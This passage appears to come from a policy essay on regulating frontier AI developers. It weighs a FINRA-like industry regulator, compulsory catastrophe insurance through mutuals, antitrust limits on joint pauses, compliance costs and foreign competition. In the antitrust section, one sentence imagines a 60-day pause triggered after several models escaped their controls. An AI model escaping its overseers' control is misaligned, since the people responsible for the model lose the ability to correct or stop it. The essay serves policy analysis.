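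By September the companies were planning to go ahead without the government. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) names the planned body and says it would follow FINRA's model. But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that it would have no government oversight. The article also says the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

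Without a law requiring developers to join, the body would lack FINRA's most important power. The nuclear operators' institute was also private, but a federal regulator and an insurer pressured its members. A company that supports outside testing in principle may still refuse a particular test. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the British government's AI testing institute before release, a first for a major model.

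Thomas's proposal would make the Frontier Model Forum the industry's regulator, under a new federal agency. Congress would set thresholds for measures such as computing power, revenue and research spending, and every developer above them would have to join the Forum. Companies could lend the Forum safety researchers to help write the rules for audits.

If a new model scored above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the developer released the model anyway, the regulator could suspend the model and fine the developer, and the agency could sue if the regulator did nothing. Another member with a similar model would face the same delay, so neither would be at a competitive disadvantage.

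The quality of the tests would depend partly on who controls the board. Thomas would give each member a seat and add independent directors. With a dozen members, the board would need at least 13 independent directors to have an independent majority, as the SEC requires at FINRA.

### FINRA's disciplinary record

FINRA can impose substantial penalties. In 2021 it fined the online broker Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine at the time, for misleading customers and for other failures, including system outages. That was about 6% of Robinhood's revenue in the previous year. By comparison, California's maximum fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of a large AI developer's revenue. FINRA also bars a few hundred people from the industry in a typical year, though it expels only a handful of firms.

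Misconduct is still fairly common among staff at FINRA's member firms. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in 2019 that 7% of US financial advisers had a record of misconduct and that about a third of these were repeat offenders. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but other firms hired many of them. The figures can't show how brokers would behave without FINRA, because every broker has to belong to it.

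Two older scandals show how such a regulator can fail. In 1994, economists noticed that Nasdaq dealers rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many popular shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The dealers had great influence in FINRA's predecessor, which had not stopped the practice. The SEC responded by requiring the regulator to have a more diverse board, with seats for the public.

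The second scandal was Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, which collapsed in 2008. FINRA and its predecessor had inspected his brokerage for years without discovering the fraud. Thomas argues that a dozen AI developers are easier to watch than thousands of brokers. This is convincing for misconduct by a single company, but a small membership would also make it easier for companies to agree on lenient rules, as the Nasdaq dealers' case suggests. Thomas also cites the SEC's repeated conclusion that the model's advantages outweigh its weaknesses, but the SEC relies on FINRA for much of its own work.

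An AI regulator would find it difficult to copy FINRA's final penalty, expulsion. When FINRA expels a brokerage, customers can move their accounts elsewhere. If a regulator shut down a leading AI developer, many businesses would lose a service they depend on, so companies might doubt that the regulator would do it. Threats to suspend one model or to fine a company a share of its revenue are more believable. The regulator could also bar executives who lie about test results, as FINRA bars brokers.

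The Constitution limits how quickly a private regulator can act. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the expulsion, because a private body may not exercise that much government power unsupervised. For this reason, Thomas would give the new agency the final say. If the same principle applied to suspending a model, the agency would need staff who could review the suspension within hours.

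### When insurers make their customers safer

A government could instead require developers to insure against the harm they might cause. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that the insurer could then act as a private regulator. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the paper.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, since someone else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer reduces harm only if its inspections, prices and conditions of cover more than make up for it. The evidence that Trout collects is mixed:

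- US drivers who let insurers monitor them in exchange for a possible discount became 30% safer.
- Insurance seems to reduce rare, severe pollution such as oil spills, but sometimes increases frequent, minor pollution.
- Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who kept damaging information out of sight, which reduced their clients' liability but not the harm.

According to Trout, insurers do most to prevent losses when they specialise, have a few large customers and face little competition, since rivals could copy their safety research. Mutual insurers, which belong to the companies they insure, have the best record. Strict liability also helps, because a company must pay for the harm even if it followed normal industry practice, so lawyers can do less to reduce the amount.

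Trout would therefore require only a few frontier developers to buy insurance, and only for specified catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer that is not its own subsidiary. The policy could not exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. Trout expects the ordinary market to offer little cover beyond $500 million, so developers would have to form a mutual, or the government could force insurers to create a joint pool, which would charge more. The mutual or pool could refuse to cover a developer that rejected its safety rules, and without cover the developer could not legally operate.

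A broader mandate would probably achieve less. If thousands of companies had to carry $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI accidents, insurers would have little reason to study each company closely. The largest developers could insure themselves through subsidiaries, so no outsider would question their judgement.

A hypothetical example shows why the insurer's ownership matters. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that does $100 billion of damage and bankrupts the developer. A precaution that costs $200 million a year would halve the risk. The table shows how much halving the risk is worth to different parties each year, assuming premiums equal expected claims.

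| Whose losses count | Yearly value of halving the risk |
|---|---|
| The victims | $500 million |
| The developer, uninsured | $50 million |
| The developer, with $2 billion of cover | $60 million |
| The developer, with $20 billion of cover | $150 million |
| Five developers that own a mutual, with $2 billion of cover, if the disaster also costs each of the other four $10 billion | $260 million |

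The precaution is worthwhile for the public, but an uninsured developer would not pay for it. Lower premiums would not persuade it to, even with $20 billion of cover, the most Trout says commercial insurers can provide. An ordinary insurer has no reason to insist on the precaution either, because the precaution would reduce its claims by at most $100 million a year. Only the mutual's owners would gain enough to insist on it, because they also fear what a rival's disaster would do to them. The case for compulsory insurance therefore depends heavily on how much damage developers think one company's accident would do to the others.

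The history of nuclear power suggests that a shared financial risk may not worry companies much until a disaster happens. US reactor operators already had specialised insurers and shared liability before the Three Mile Island accident, but they created their mutual insurer and inspection body only afterwards. Trout sees this history as evidence for mutuals and for collecting premiums in advance. Thomas argues that insurance works best alongside government regulation, and points out that private nuclear insurers offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial airliner.

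Insurance also fits some AI risks better than others. Trout acknowledges that insurers struggle with intentional misuse, because criminals change their methods. A court might also decide that a developer isn't liable for a weapon a stranger built with its model, leaving the developer with no liability to insure. A legislature would have to settle who is liable before an insurance duty could do much about misuse.

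Nobody has accident data for catastrophic AI failures, so premiums would be rough guesses. Trout replies that insurers can still require particular practices, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication, and charge more to companies that deploy AI more widely. These measures would somewhat restrain a reckless developer, but they are much like the rules a good regulator would impose.

### What antitrust law forbids and allows

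A regulator or a mutual set up by law could give competitors legal protection to agree on safety rules. Without such a law, they have to consider the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, such as agreements to fix prices, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

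In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) describes a joint pause as the most difficult case. A single developer can stop training a dangerous model without breaking antitrust law, but if five agree to stop together, a court may see competitors restricting output, which is one of the main things the law exists to prevent. A good motive might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they had to ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings, holding that the rule of reason does not allow the defence that competition itself is unreasonable.

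Other kinds of cooperation carry much less legal risk. Companies can usually test models together, share safety research and develop technical standards, provided they do not use this work as cover for dividing up the market. A federal law on joint research requires courts to judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. The law does not protect agreements that restrict output.

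In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Fladgate reports that in 2026 they were negotiating a legally binding agreement to do so again, in which they would promise not to keep each other's data. Both arrangements concern models already on the market. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust enforcement may have kept unreleased models out of the 2025 exercise, though the companies also had trade secrets to protect.

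In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left the law less clear than it could be. But companies can still ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan, so uncertainty about joint testing is by itself a weak argument for a broad exemption.

In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let leading developers coordinate on safety standards. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the call to slow down. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, and warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

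The antitrust waiver matters less on its own than in combination with new regulation. If the leading companies only agreed to pause, smaller rivals could use the time to catch up. The pause would protect the leaders' position if they also obtained rules that held everyone else back. Customers could lose in either case, because companies that slow down together have less need to cut prices or improve their products.

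Felstead proposes that Congress allow joint restrictions on output only when they demonstrably reduce a risk, under a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review. For example, companies might pause for 60 days after several models had escaped their controls. A federal official would confirm the danger and attend the meetings, and the companies would have no reason to discuss prices or customers.

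Even a well-designed waiver could not make any developer join an agreement. In the earlier example of ten developers, once members lost sales to outsiders, an agreement needed at least eight members to last without the threat of a mandate. A waiver removes a legal obstacle for those eight but doesn't bring in a developer that prefers to take their customers. A law ordering every large developer to pause would largely avoid both problems, since the companies would be obeying the law instead of agreeing among themselves.

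### Who can afford the rules

In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. The planned standards body gives him some grounds for concern, since three of the largest developers are designing rules that might later apply to their competitors.

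Thomas thinks compliance would cost too little to keep anyone out, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power. This is true of companies that spend that much, but if audits and tests cost $30 million a year, they would take 0.15% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and 6% of the revenue of one that earns $500 million. Insurance could cost far more. At a premium of 10% of the insured amount, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million, or 1% of the larger company's revenue and 40% of the smaller one's.

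Size thresholds can spare small companies these costs, but they also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Trout suggests that the required cover could grow with a company's activity, which has the same weakness. It would be better to give every new model above a modest level of ability a cheap screening test, and to require expensive tests only for those that show dangerous abilities. The government or the larger members could pay for a small developer's tests, which would lower the barrier to entry without exempting anyone.

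Rules can favour established companies even when compliance is cheap. A regulator might approve only the safeguards its founding members already use, or take six months to examine a newcomer's model. Staff on loan from a large developer might see a competitor's unreleased work. Thomas relies on public comment and the supervising agency to catch anticompetitive rules, but both are better at catching a bad rule than a slow or biased examination. Deadlines for decisions, independent testers and a right of appeal would help make examinations prompt and fair.

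### Developers abroad and open-weight models

A US regulator would be most effective at preventing accidents at US companies. If American developers caused half the risk of accidents and the rules cut their share by 80%, the total risk would fall by 40% even if foreign companies changed nothing. US rules would mainly delay misuse, which could give governments time to prepare vaccines or software companies time to fix vulnerabilities.

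That time could shrink if the rules slowed American companies down. If those companies were ten months ahead of less careful foreign rivals, a two-month pause in all development would use up a fifth of their lead. A two-month test before release would use up less of it, since the developer could work on its next model in the meantime. Foreign competition is therefore a stronger argument against a long national pause than against compulsory testing.

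The US could make foreign companies pass the same tests before they sell AI services to American customers. There is a precedent in aviation, where the US has assessed since the 1990s whether other countries supervise their airlines properly. Airlines from countries that fail cannot open new routes to the US. The Basel accord also spread partly because foreign banks needed access to New York and London. A rule for AI would prevent careless foreign companies from undercutting careful ones in the American market, but it would give them no reason to be careful in countries without such a rule.

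The rules would also do little to prevent misuse of open-weight models. The government could forbid cloud companies to host an untested model and businesses to build products on it, but a criminal could still run a copy privately. Open-weight developers would also find the rules harder to meet. They cannot monitor users or withdraw a model after release, so an insurer might refuse to cover them at any price. This may be justified for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but applying the same rules to harmless models would seriously harm competition.

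An international agreement could go further by giving countries a reason to join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside. It later added a fund to help poorer countries comply, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. But similar restrictions would be much harder to enforce on computer files, which can be copied without going through customs.

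Governments have more control over the chips that developers need to train large models. Felstead notes that a Taiwanese company has a near monopoly on making the most advanced chips, and that the Dutch company ASML has a similar position in the market for machines needed to produce them. Countries could in principle sell chips only to developers that accept inspections. This would not affect existing models, and it would become less effective as developers learned to do more with less computing power.

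No such agreement exists. In November 2026 the US and nine other countries promised to protect their AI supply chains together, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. Their declaration sets up a working group on security and resilience, but it does not commit them to testing models or limiting the models' risks. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed it.
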